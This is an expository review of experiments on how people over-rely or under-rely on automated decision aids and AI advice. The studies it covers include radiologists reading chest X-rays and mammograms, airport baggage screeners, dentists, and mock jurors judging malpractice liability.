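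*Leaving money on the table* tested both predictions with 127 participants, assigning different people to different levels of task difficulty and aid reliability. Performance was furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, and the loss of accuracy was substantial. The study's explanation is that people don't increase their dependence enough when the aid improves or when they need it more. Designers therefore can't count on a better aid to solve the problem, because operators waste more of the improvement as the aid gets better.

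### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Most of these participants were novices, but a large experiment found that professional radiologists also made poor use of AI advice. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* does give some reason to expect more from professionals, because it found that the people who did well with a face recognition system tended to be those who were already good at matching faces.

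In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each condition, such as an opacity in the lungs, they gave the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI, a 2019 academic system called CheXpert, used only the X-ray and gave its predictions as probabilities. Before starting, the radiologists learned how CheXpert had performed in earlier tests and saw its output for 50 example patients.

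There is no definitive test for most of these conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the averaged judgment of five experienced chest radiologists. These experts also saw the clinical history, which gives a person with the same history an advantage over the AI. CheXpert still ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the participants did. Its area under the curve was 0.85, which means that it assigned a higher probability to a patient with a condition than to one without it 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the AI's and a radiologist's predictions would have reached 0.88.

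When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their own probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. But on average their answers came no closer to the experts', and reading took about 4% longer. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average error by 4%. The average effect of AI assistance was zero because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range.

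To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the probabilities that the same radiologist gave for the same patient with and without the AI. They estimated the weights in this equation:

log odds reported = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log odds from own reading

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and someone who combined independent evidence correctly would set both weights to 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's output is 16 times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the probability should rise to 80%. With the estimated weights, it rises to only 38%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect".

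Underweighting alone can't explain the cases where the AI made radiologists' decisions worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who weights their own reading correctly and the AI's new information too lightly never makes a worse decision because of the AI, since they still adjust their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. The radiologists must therefore have made a second mistake. In the best-fitting model, they treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray.

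Suppose 15% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%, and the AI gives 35% because of the same shadow. The AI has added no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 30%. But because 35% is well above the usual 15%, it looks like further evidence, and with the estimated weights the radiologist goes up to 39%, giving the AI more weight than it deserves. So although the experiment is good evidence that professionals under-use new information from an AI, under-reliance explains only part of the missing benefit.

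Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how a hospital should divide the work if radiologists keep using AI this way. They found that either the AI or an unaided radiologist should decide most cases, and that few should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. Even where the AI is confident and its advice helps, radiologists with the AI do worse than the AI alone, because they adjust their assessments only part of the way towards its prediction. If they combined the information correctly, far more cases would go to the radiologist and AI together.

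The AI's predictions did improve the average performance of 48% of the radiologists. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for traits that predict who benefits, using data on 140 radiologists from the same experiment. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools were not reliable predictors, so a hospital can't assume that its senior staff will use the advice well.

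*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) examines how the weight people give to advice depends on what they already believe. In its experiment, 377 people in the United States each saw 160 photographs of faces. For each face, they gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their answer. On average they moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. They moved furthest when it contradicted a confident first answer, and less when they had been unsure.

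Under Bayes' rule, the opposite should happen. A recommendation that is four times as likely when the person is over 21 should move someone from 50% to 80%, but someone at 5% only to about 17%. Simple underweighting would make both shifts smaller, but the first would still be larger. Consistent with this, Kovach and colleagues found that two other models of updating predicted the data better than the kind that Agarwal and colleagues used. A single weight may therefore describe how much radiologists use AI on average, but not how their use varies from case to case. If operators behave like these participants, they neglect the advice most in uncertain cases, where it could help them most.

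### When caution is reasonable

All of this counts as under-reliance only if operators had good reason to believe the aid's stated reliability and should have cared only about accuracy. Neither condition is obviously met. For example, a participant may suspect that psychologists exaggerate the aid's reliability, and a screener may know that the manufacturer tested the aid on images that were easier than real bags.

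The criterion shift that Bartlett and McCarley estimated would have been ideal for an aid that was right about 78% of the time, but their aid was right 93% of the time. It would have been hard for participants to keep doubting the aid that much, because each trial had only two possible answers and the feedback therefore also showed whether the aid had been right. Over 150 aided trials, including practice, they would have seen it succeed about 140 times, compared with 117 for a 78% reliable aid. They may not have kept count, but in that case they failed to learn from the evidence rather than having a reasonable doubt.

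Feedback is rarer in the other experiments, so mistrust is harder to rule out there. Still, telling people more about the system's accuracy did not solve the problem. Carragher and Hancock stated the system's accuracy in some experiments and withheld it in another, and the accurate systems outperformed the teams using them either way. Participants in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) also did worse than the system after being truthfully told about its accuracy. Kovach and colleagues told half their participants how accurate the AI was and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21. Both halves updated their beliefs in the same pattern.

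Some caution can help at a real checkpoint, where an aid may be less reliable than its manufacturer states. Suppose the stated reliability is 93% but the aid is right on only 85% of local bags. An operator with a d′ of 2 who trusts the stated figure and shifts accordingly gets 898 bags in 1,000 right, and one who shifts half as far gets 904. If the stated figure is correct, however, the cautious operator gets 930 instead of 949. The half-sized shift gains 6 correct decisions in the first case and loses 19 in the second, so it is better only if the operator considers 85% at least about three times as likely as 93%.

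Radiologists have another reason to be cautious, because an AI that reads the same X-ray deserves less weight than an independent opinion. Agarwal and colleagues accounted for this in one of their models and still estimated that radiologists gave the AI's new information a weight of only 0.53, compared with 1.02 for their own reading. Bartlett and McCarley's participants didn't have this reason to discount their aid, because its evidence was independent of the dots.

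Responsibility for errors is a different kind of reason for overruling an aid. Fear of missing a knife can explain why a screener overrules "clear", but not why people overrule both verdicts too often, as they did in the dot experiments. To do that, an operator would have to mind errors made by following the aid more than errors made by overruling it. Bartlett and McCarley's participants behaved as if errors made by following the aid were about four times as bad. In the third experiment, participants lost 5 points for either kind of error, and they used the aid no better.

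Outside the laboratory, an operator might well see the two kinds of error differently. Having followed the computer's advice can be a poor excuse for missing a cancer, especially for a physician who would have found it alone. The physician might then reasonably overrule the AI more often than accuracy alone would justify. Doing so still lowers the team's performance and harms the patients whose correct AI diagnoses the physician rejects.

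Agarwal and colleagues found little sign that such concerns explain their results. Some of their radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, and the AI's effect on them did not differ significantly from its effect on the others. Radiologists also lowered their probability estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and this is where its advice helped them most clearly. This counts against the possibility, which the researchers considered, that fear of liability made radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it. But the patients were past cases and no one could sue over a mistake, so the experiment can't show how much less weight radiologists would give the AI if they could be blamed for following it.

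## How does over-reliance lower the team's performance?

Over-reliance can make the team perform worse than the operator would alone, because the operator may give up right answers for the aid's wrong advice, or may stop looking carefully once they have an aid. An operator who under-relies on a good aid usually still does better than they would alone.

### Three ways to miss a knife

Suppose a bag contains a knife but the aid labels the bag "clear". The screener may notice what looks like a blade but decide that the aid must be right. Or the screener may see "clear", glance at the image and never notice the blade. An aid that marks suspicious places can cause a different mistake. If it frames an umbrella handle, the screener may correctly decide that the handle is harmless and let the bag through without finding the knife in the opposite corner.

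Mosier and Skitka (1996) describe "automation bias", in which an aid's advice sways a decision that should rest on all the available information. "Complacency", a term from research on people who supervise automated processes, means checking those processes too little. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, point out that the two overlap, since someone who follows advice without checking it shows both. Researchers call it "attentional tunnelling" when a mark or display draws attention away from the rest of the scene.

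Tunnelling is easy to mistake for under-reliance. In the umbrella example, the screener rejected the aid's correct verdict that the bag contained a knife, so a count based on outcomes would record under-reliance. But the screener's mistake was relying too heavily on the frame to decide where to search.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, separates omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid failed to report it, from commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction. In one experiment, 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students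 followed an average of 3.9 of these instructions, even though the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. The students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so excessive trust doesn't explain this.

Manzey and colleagues review experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, depending on the experiment. Most of them had not called up all the readings they needed to check it. Manzey and colleagues' own second experiment suggests that some people see the contradictory readings but discount them, and that others look at the readings without taking them in. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from a record of decisions alone, although they call for different remedies.

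### How a team can do worse than the operator alone

With the 93% reliable aid from the bag-screening example, even complete over-reliance would not make the team perform worse than the operator alone. If the operator accepted every verdict without looking, the team would make only 16 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 than with ideal reliance.

A less reliable aid is more dangerous. Suppose the manufacturer says the aid is 93% reliable, but it is right on only 75% of the bags at this airport.

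| What the operator does | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 841 |
| Searches as carefully as before, with the ideal criterion shift | 873 |
| Searches as carefully as before, but shifts as if the aid were 93% reliable | 836 |
| Searches less carefully (d′ falls from 2 to 1), with the ideal shift | 777 |
| Always follows the aid | 750 |

The operator who believes the manufacturer makes 111 more correct decisions than they would alone on the 750 bags where the aid is right. On the 250 bags where the aid is wrong, they make only 94 correct decisions, compared with 210 alone. That is a loss of 116, so the operator makes five fewer correct decisions overall.

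Searching less carefully lowers the team's performance more. The operator in the fourth row knows exactly how reliable the aid is and weighs its output perfectly, but has less evidence of their own to combine with it. The models in the earlier sections assume that an operator's own sensitivity stays the same when an aid is present. But if the aid makes people search less, even a team that combines its evidence perfectly can perform worse than an unaided operator.

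### Computer marks on mammograms

Before the current generation of AI, many radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious places on a mammogram. In an early evaluation, the R2 ImageChecker tool marked around 90% of cancers. It also placed about two marks on each case, so readers had to dismiss most of the marks. In a British trial, 50 film readers judged 180 cases with and without the tool's marks, deciding each time whether to recall the woman for more tests. On average, the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers found or how many healthy women they recalled.

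The tool had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers in that trial, too few to show how readers respond to its misses. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore gave 20 of the same readers a new set of 60 cases. It contained 30 cancers, and the tool had failed to mark 20 of them correctly. It had placed no marks on some of these and had marked only harmless places on others. The researchers tried to make the set resemble the earlier ones so that readers wouldn't notice how much worse the tool did on these cases.

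The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. Alberdi and colleagues had 19 other readers judge the same cases without marks to find out whether the cases were simply difficult. These readers found significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest for the cancers that the tool had not marked correctly.

The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they couldn't assign readers at random. More of the readers who saw the marks were radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), but this should have helped that group if it had any effect. A more serious limitation is that the readers had learned to use the tool when it marked about 70% of cancers, and nobody told them that it now marked only a third of them. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when an aid gets worse without warning, but it probably exaggerates the harm in normal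 use.

Readers who expect help from the tool may search the films less thoroughly before looking at its marks, or may dismiss a faint shadow when they see that the tool has not marked it. The instructions should have prevented this, since they told readers to study the films in the usual way first, so that the marks could only add to what they had already found. The manufacturer's labelling also stated that the tool, properly used, did not raise the risk of missing a lesion.

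A study reported in the trade publication Patient Care shows the same pattern with a less extreme mix of cases. Of the cancers the software marked, doctors found 82.7% without its help and 83.1% with it. Of the cancers it left unmarked, they found 37.4% without its help and only 30.1% with it. The harm per unmarked cancer is about 18 times the benefit per marked one, so the software would reduce the number of cancers found if it left more than about 5% of them unmarked. If it left 30% unmarked, doctors would find 19 fewer out of every 1,000 cancers.

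Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, went back to the British trial to see whether its average of zero concealed gains and losses. They rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the marks. They also rated each reader's ability without the marks, as

discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

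Here sensitivity is the share of cancers the reader recalls (the hit rate, not d′), and specificity is the share of healthy cases the reader doesn't recall. A reader who recalled cases at random would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. The readers in the trial scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

With the software's marks, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, or about 32 more in 1,980 readings. But the six best readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers, or about 13 fewer in 90 readings. The software had failed to mark most of these difficult cancers.

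The estimated loss is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 3 to 26 points, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing the data. Some of the six readers may also have ranked highest because they were lucky in the session without marks, and would then have done worse in the other session anyway. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the result, because a reader's overall score was not significantly related to how many cancers they found. But the p-value for that relationship was 0.08, so this is weak evidence against luck. The analysis does show that a trial can find no average effect even if an aid helps some readers and harms others.

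### When the aid marks the wrong object

CAD marks are easy to ignore because most of them are false, but people find it harder to ignore a cue that leads them straight to one object. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), students wore an augmented-reality headset and searched a room for one of 48 objects built from toy blocks. Before each search, they saw a picture of the object. The headset then gave no help, showed an arrow pointing to the object, highlighted it on a small map or kept its picture in view. For half of the 56 participants, 17% of the cues were wrong, and in those trials a similar object had replaced the right one. Participants could answer that the object wasn't there.

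| Help from the headset | Right when the cue is correct | Right when the cue is wrong | Right overall with 17% wrong cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% | 76% |
| Picture | 80% | 43% | 74% |
| None | – | – | 65% |

The arrow was the best cue on average, but among the worst when it was wrong. Participants who followed it had to compare the object in front of them with their memory of the picture, and they apparently often skipped this step. Keeping the picture in view made the comparison easier, but the search took longer than with no cue. If people kept responding the same way, the arrow would become worse than the picture once more than 23% of cues were wrong, and worse than no help above 32%. However, they would probably start checking an arrow that was wrong so often.

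Each search had only one target, so this experiment couldn't show whether the arrow made people overlook other targets. Warden and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found this effect. Soldiers whose headsets marked one type of target detected fewer of the other, unmarked high-priority threats.

In X-ray screening, the harm from a wrong cue depends on what it marks. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2020) had 120 students search bags for guns and knives with an aid that framed suspicious objects. When the aid gave a false alarm, half the students saw it frame an object shaped like a weapon, such as a roller support resembling a gun. For the other half, it framed an object in the same bags that looked nothing like a weapon, such as a plastic box.

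Students who saw the plausible false alarms had a d′ of 2.14 and complied with 79% of the aid's alarms, compared with 2.57 and 70% for the others. Judging from each group's average d′ and criterion, these students stopped about 19% of the harmless bags and the others about 7%. (The article describes the change in criterion the other way round, which contradicts its own formula and compliance figures.) Because the bags were the same, the difference must come from which object the aid framed. The main test had no unaided group, so the experiment doesn't show whether plausible false alarms are worse than no aid.

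As an aid improves, its remaining mistakes may become harder for operators to catch. A better detector may stop mistaking boxes for guns before it stops mistaking roller supports for guns. Its remaining errors would then be the ones that people also find hardest to reject.

### Radiologists and dentists with AI advice

In the best-known study of automation bias with AI, also from mammography, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI. These ratings were correct for the first ten mammograms, used as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The most experienced group of radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's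 *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Experience | Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Approximate total for the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| High | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right. The most experienced radiologists were much better at resisting wrong ratings, but they were still right on fewer than half of the mammograms the AI had misjudged.

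The radiologists never rated the mammograms without the advice, so the drop from about 80% to 20% doesn't measure how much harm it did. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult for them anyway, as in the Swedish eardrum study. The least experienced group was right on 62% of the mammograms overall, so the wrong advice lowered their accuracy only if they would have done better than that without help. They also rejected a good deal of correct advice, since copying every rating would have made them right on 70%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the results don't carry over directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

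In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with a commercial AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The AI gave at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

When the AI gave a false alarm, the three least experienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm in only 7 of 30 judgments, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 judgments both with and without the AI. This fits Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience protects against wrong advice, but goes further, since the most experienced radiologists here showed no effect. With only three of them, the study could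 easily have missed a moderate effect.

The AI still helped overall. The radiologists found 97% of the aneurysms with it and 88% without it, were equally accurate on patients who had none, and needed about a quarter less time. The least experienced group found 100% of the aneurysms with it, up from 69%. Their accuracy on patients without aneurysms fell from 81% to 66%, though this could be chance. Because a missed aneurysm can be fatal, finding more of them might be worth the extra false alarms. But Kim and colleagues selected scans on which the AI had raised false alarms, not scans on which it had missed aneurysms, so the study provides little evidence about whether the AI makes radiologists search less. Some participants warned that it encourages complacency.

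The evidence from dentists is also mixed. *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a randomized trial in which 60 dental faculty members and 62 students looked for bone loss between the roots of teeth on X-ray images. Participants without AI were right 87.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for those who saw the AI's findings drawn on the image and 84.4% for those who read them as text. The differences were not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that AI lowered accuracy. However, students who saw the drawings agreed with the AI's mistakes significantly more often on some difficult teeth, which is evidence of over-reliance in those cases.

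By contrast, *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists* found that AI clearly helped inexperienced dentists. Twelve dentists with at most three years of experience examined 402 X-ray images for tooth decay. They found 82.4% of the decayed teeth with AI and 67.4% without it, while the AI alone found 79.2%. They correctly identified 97% of healthy teeth with or without AI.

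These results are compatible because inexperienced readers have the most to gain from correct advice and are the least able to reject wrong advice. The overall effect therefore depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Studies designed to include many wrong AI verdicts can show how people respond to an error, but not how much harm such errors do in a clinic where the AI makes fewer of them.

### Why operators miss rare errors

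A more reliable aid makes fewer errors, but an operator catches a smaller share of them. This is true even when the operator relies on the aid to the ideal degree, because overruling a more reliable aid requires stronger evidence. The numbers below are for an operator with a d′ of 2 and the ideal criterion shift.

| Aid's reliability | Aid's errors in 1,000 bags | Share the operator corrects | Errors left |
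|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 79% | 85 |
| 85% | 150 | 55% | 67 |
| 96% | 40 | 28% | 29 |
| 99% | 10 | 10% | 9 |

The same operator would get 84% of these bags right without the aid. With a 99% reliable aid, a perfect operator accepts nine of its ten errors, because acting on the evidence that exposes them would also mean rejecting too many correct verdicts.

But operators may also miss errors they should have caught. In the life-support experiments, participants who had never seen the aid fail checked its diagnoses less thoroughly than those who had. Most operators who work with a very reliable aid have never seen it fail. If one bag in 20 contains a knife and the aid misses one knife in 100, it wrongly clears a knife only once in 2,000 bags. In everyday work, the screener may not learn of the mistake, since a bag that both the screener and the aid clear goes straight through.

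The table assumes that the screener searches every image equally carefully. But a screener who sees 1,999 bags without such a mistake has little reason to do so. If they start to only glance at images after a "clear" verdict, almost nothing goes wrong for a long time, so the decline in their ability to catch the remaining errors goes unnoticed.

### Good averages and severe cases

In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid were right on 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and students without it on 83.7. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked properly, which more than made up for the extra omissions. Yet nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six of its wrong instructions. The average would have been a poor guide to the aid's value if one of those six events had been an engine fire.

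In the bag-screening example, the aid's errors also cause some misses, even with ideal reliance. If 500 of the 1,000 bags contain a knife, the operator misses 79 knives working alone and only 25 or 26 with the 93% reliable aid. But the aid wrongly clears 33 of the bags with knives. The operator would have found 28 of those knives working alone, but finds only 12 or 13 with the aid, so about 15 knives get through because of its advice.

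That is a good trade if the 15 are a random selection. It may be a bad one if the aid's errors are mostly on one kind of weapon, such as ceramic blades, because the team then gets worse at finding that kind while its overall accuracy improves. A smuggler who learned of the weakness could exploit it. In mammography, the equivalent would be a type of tumour that the software rarely marks. Researchers can detect this problem only if they report results separately for each kind of target and include enough of the rare ones.

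It is even harder to tell whether over-reliance caused a single disaster, because nobody knows what the same people would have decided without the aid. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes a US strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during a campaign that used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. Press reports citing US officials blame over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, but Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

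## What makes operators rely too much or too little, and does changing it help?

In two sets of experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 slides of terrain. They got advice that the researchers said came from a program that scans photographs for contrasts. The students seemed to rely on this advice too much in the first experiment and too little in the later ones.

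In the first experiment, students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. The aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. At every accuracy level, students erred more often when the aid was wrong (27%) than when it was right (13%). Dzindolet and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, since an answer that comes first can replace the student's own judgment.

In the later experiments, students answered and rated their confidence before they saw the aid's verdict. After the last slide, some of them learned how many errors they and the aid had made. The students then chose whether to be rewarded for their own decisions or the aid's, at $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision on ten randomly chosen slides. Among students who knew that the aid had done far better, 81% chose their own decisions. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67%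 ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

Dzindolet and colleagues explain the contrast by the timing of the advice, but they also measured reliance in two different ways. The first measure is an error rate on individual slides, while the second is a single choice about the aid as a whole, made after the work was over. The students also had little money at stake in that choice. If a student was wrong on 20% of slides and the aid on 10%, choosing the aid would have earned an average of $4.50 instead of $4.00.

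The first measure also makes over-reliance look worse than it was. If the two error rates applied to the 90% reliable aid, students would have made about 5 errors on the 20 slides where it was wrong and about 23 on the 180 where it was right, so they would have made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. With the 60% reliable aid, the figures would be about 22 and 16. The experiments therefore don't establish that showing the advice first turns under-reliance into over-reliance.

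### Trust and self-confidence

In one of the later soldier experiments, 23% of students said they made their choice because they trusted the aid less than themselves. This fits a common hypothesis that people follow an aid when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own ability, and otherwise do the task themselves.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this with 80 students acting as quality inspectors. The students saw vertical bars, whose average length differed between intact and faulty products, and decided whether to pass or reject each product. After working alone, half got an aid that was better at the task than they were, and half got one that was worse. In each group, half also learned after every decision whether they had been right.

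| | Better aid (90% reliable) | Worse aid (70% reliable) |
|---|---|---|
| d′ of the aid alone | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| d′ of students alone | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| d′ with the aid, no feedback | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| d′ with the aid and feedback | 2.48 | 1.61 |
| d′ with ideal use of the verdicts | 2.83 | 1.98 |

The last row applies the contingent criterion model to the students' average d′. The other figures are Wiczorek and Meyer's.

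Students' confidence in their own decisions averaged 3.48 on a five-point scale. After they practised with the aid, their trust averaged 3.35 for the better aid and 2.53 for the worse one. Students with the worse aid followed it to some extent, and their d′ fell. According to the hypothesis, they should have ignored it. Students' confidence did not correlate with how much they followed the aid.

Trust correlated with following the aid's "pass" verdicts (r = 0.31), but this is weak evidence that trust led students to follow them. The reported p-value implies that the correlation covers both groups together. Students with the better aid trusted it more and followed it more, which could produce the correlation even if trust made no difference within either group.

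Ideal use of the worse aid would have raised the students' d′ slightly, to 1.98, although Wiczorek and Meyer think the students should have ignored it altogether. On average, the students did not give its advice far too much weight. The ideal shift in their criterion was 0.95, and they shifted it by 0.7 without feedback and 1.1 with it.

They may instead have followed the aid on the wrong trials. A student who copied the worse aid's verdict on a random 22% of trials and ignored it on the rest would have a criterion shift of 0.7 and a d′ of 1.6, the same as the students without feedback. Tikhomirov and colleagues' experiments also suggested that people sometimes simply defer to the aid. Tiredness may have contributed too, because every student worked alone first and with the aid afterwards.

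Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, feeling they should accept some of its advice and contribute something themselves, whether or not this improves the result. Advice between people shows a similar pattern. In one study they cite, experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice, while novices accepted no more than 40% of any advice. This would explain why people rely too little on a good aid and too much on a poor one.

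### False alarms, misses and rare targets

Meyer distinguishes two ways of following an aid that gives alarms. Compliance means acting when the aid gives an alarm. Reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, means not acting when the aid is silent or reports that all is clear. Wiczorek and Meyer measure both against the operator's criterion without an aid:

compliance = c alone − c after an alarm

reliance on silence = c after no alarm − c alone

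False alarms are a reason to doubt an aid's alarms, while misses are a reason to doubt it when it gives no alarm. If an aid gives many false alarms but almost never misses a target, the operator should check its alarms but can rely on it when it gives none. Operators who experience many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect.

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, Knocton studied operators' reliance in a simulated search for underwater mines. The number of false alarms affected how ready participants were to report a mine, unless they knew the system's false-alarm rate. Participants who knew the rate trusted the system more and kept a steadier criterion for reporting a mine. This doesn't necessarily mean they were more accurate, since people can be consistently too cautious.

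False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when targets are rare. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport aid that detects 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of harmless bags. If one bag in 100 contains a threat, 10,000 bags produce 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of alarms are correct. When the aid gives no alarm, it misses a threat in only about one bag in 1,900.

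People often overlook this, a mistake known as base-rate neglect. An officer who hears that the aid is "95% accurate" may expect 95% of its alarms to be right and comply too readily. After a week of false alarms, the same officer may overcorrect and ignore them. Du and colleagues make a different mistake when they conclude that the officer needs to check only 16 alarms out of 100. The officer doesn't know which 16 are right, and checking all 100 is worthwhile if a missed threat is more than about five times as bad as a needless search.

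*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* tested how people respond when an AI misjudges how common a disease is. Its 46 lay participants diagnosed a cold, influenza or dengue fever from lists of symptoms, first alone and then with AI advice. One AI had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other had learned mostly from dengue cases and diagnosed dengue too often. Participants read that colds were very common and dengue very rare. Each AI was right on half of the cases shown.

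With the balanced AI, participants corrected 55% of their wrong answers when the AI was right (RAIR) and kept 58% of their right answers when it was wrong (RSR). With the dengue-heavy AI, they corrected 12% and kept 75%, so they switched to its wrong advice (25%) about twice as often as to its correct advice (12%).

The article suggests that participants noticed the bias and stopped relying on the AI. But far more of the patients shown with this AI had dengue than the disease's stated rarity would imply. A participant who took the stated rarity seriously would have rejected many correct dengue diagnoses, which would count as under-reliance even though it was a sensible use of the information they had.

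The evidence for base-rate neglect was mixed. Before seeing advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, as they should have, but chose influenza about as often as a cold. As they saw more cases with the dengue-heavy AI, they chose dengue more often even before seeing its advice. An AI may therefore influence how common people think a target is, as well as their decisions in individual cases.

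### Expertise

In mammography and in scans for aneurysms, experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI advice better than inexperienced ones. In baggage screening, however, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that experts followed an aid more than novices did. It compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students as they searched X-ray images for guns and knives. Half of each group could use an aid that never missed a weapon but sometimes gave a false alarm or framed the wrong object.

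The screeners reported a weapon after 76% of the aid's alarms and the students after 58%. When the aid reported no weapon, the screeners agreed 96% of the time and the students 88%. Yet only the students had a higher d′ with the aid than without it. The article suggests that screeners used the aid to confirm decisions they had already made, while students used it as a guide.

The difference may have little to do with reliance. Like the agreement fraction, both measures are higher for people who are more often right themselves, even if the aid doesn't influence them. Judging from each group's average d′ and criterion, if a fifth of the aid's alarms were false, screeners who ignored it would still have reported a weapon after about 65% of its alarms, and students after about 49%. Screeners would have agreed with 93% of its "no target" verdicts, and students with 87%. This accounts for nearly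 all of the difference between the groups, and would also explain why the aid didn't improve the screeners' results.

### The legal risk of overruling an AI

A physician may worry about being blamed for following bad advice, but rejecting good advice can carry a greater legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% did in the lung cancer case.

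In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), lead researcher Michael Bernstein says that missing something an AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI. His study had 1,334 participants, according to AZmed, a vendor of radiology AI. The shares of jurors who found the radiologist liable were lower when the AI had also missed the problem, at 50.0% and 63.5%, than when the AI had found it. When jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who found the radiologist liable for the missed brain bleed dropped from 72.9% to 48.8%.

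These jurors knew that the patient had been ill. A radiologist who rightly overrules a false alarm doesn't end up in court over it, so the legal risk comes almost entirely from rejecting correct alarms. That risk gives radiologists a reason to comply with alarms even when they doubt them, and to order more scans. Bernstein calls this a concern about "defensive medicine". The experiments measured what jurors think, but didn't test whether radiologists change their decisions because of it.

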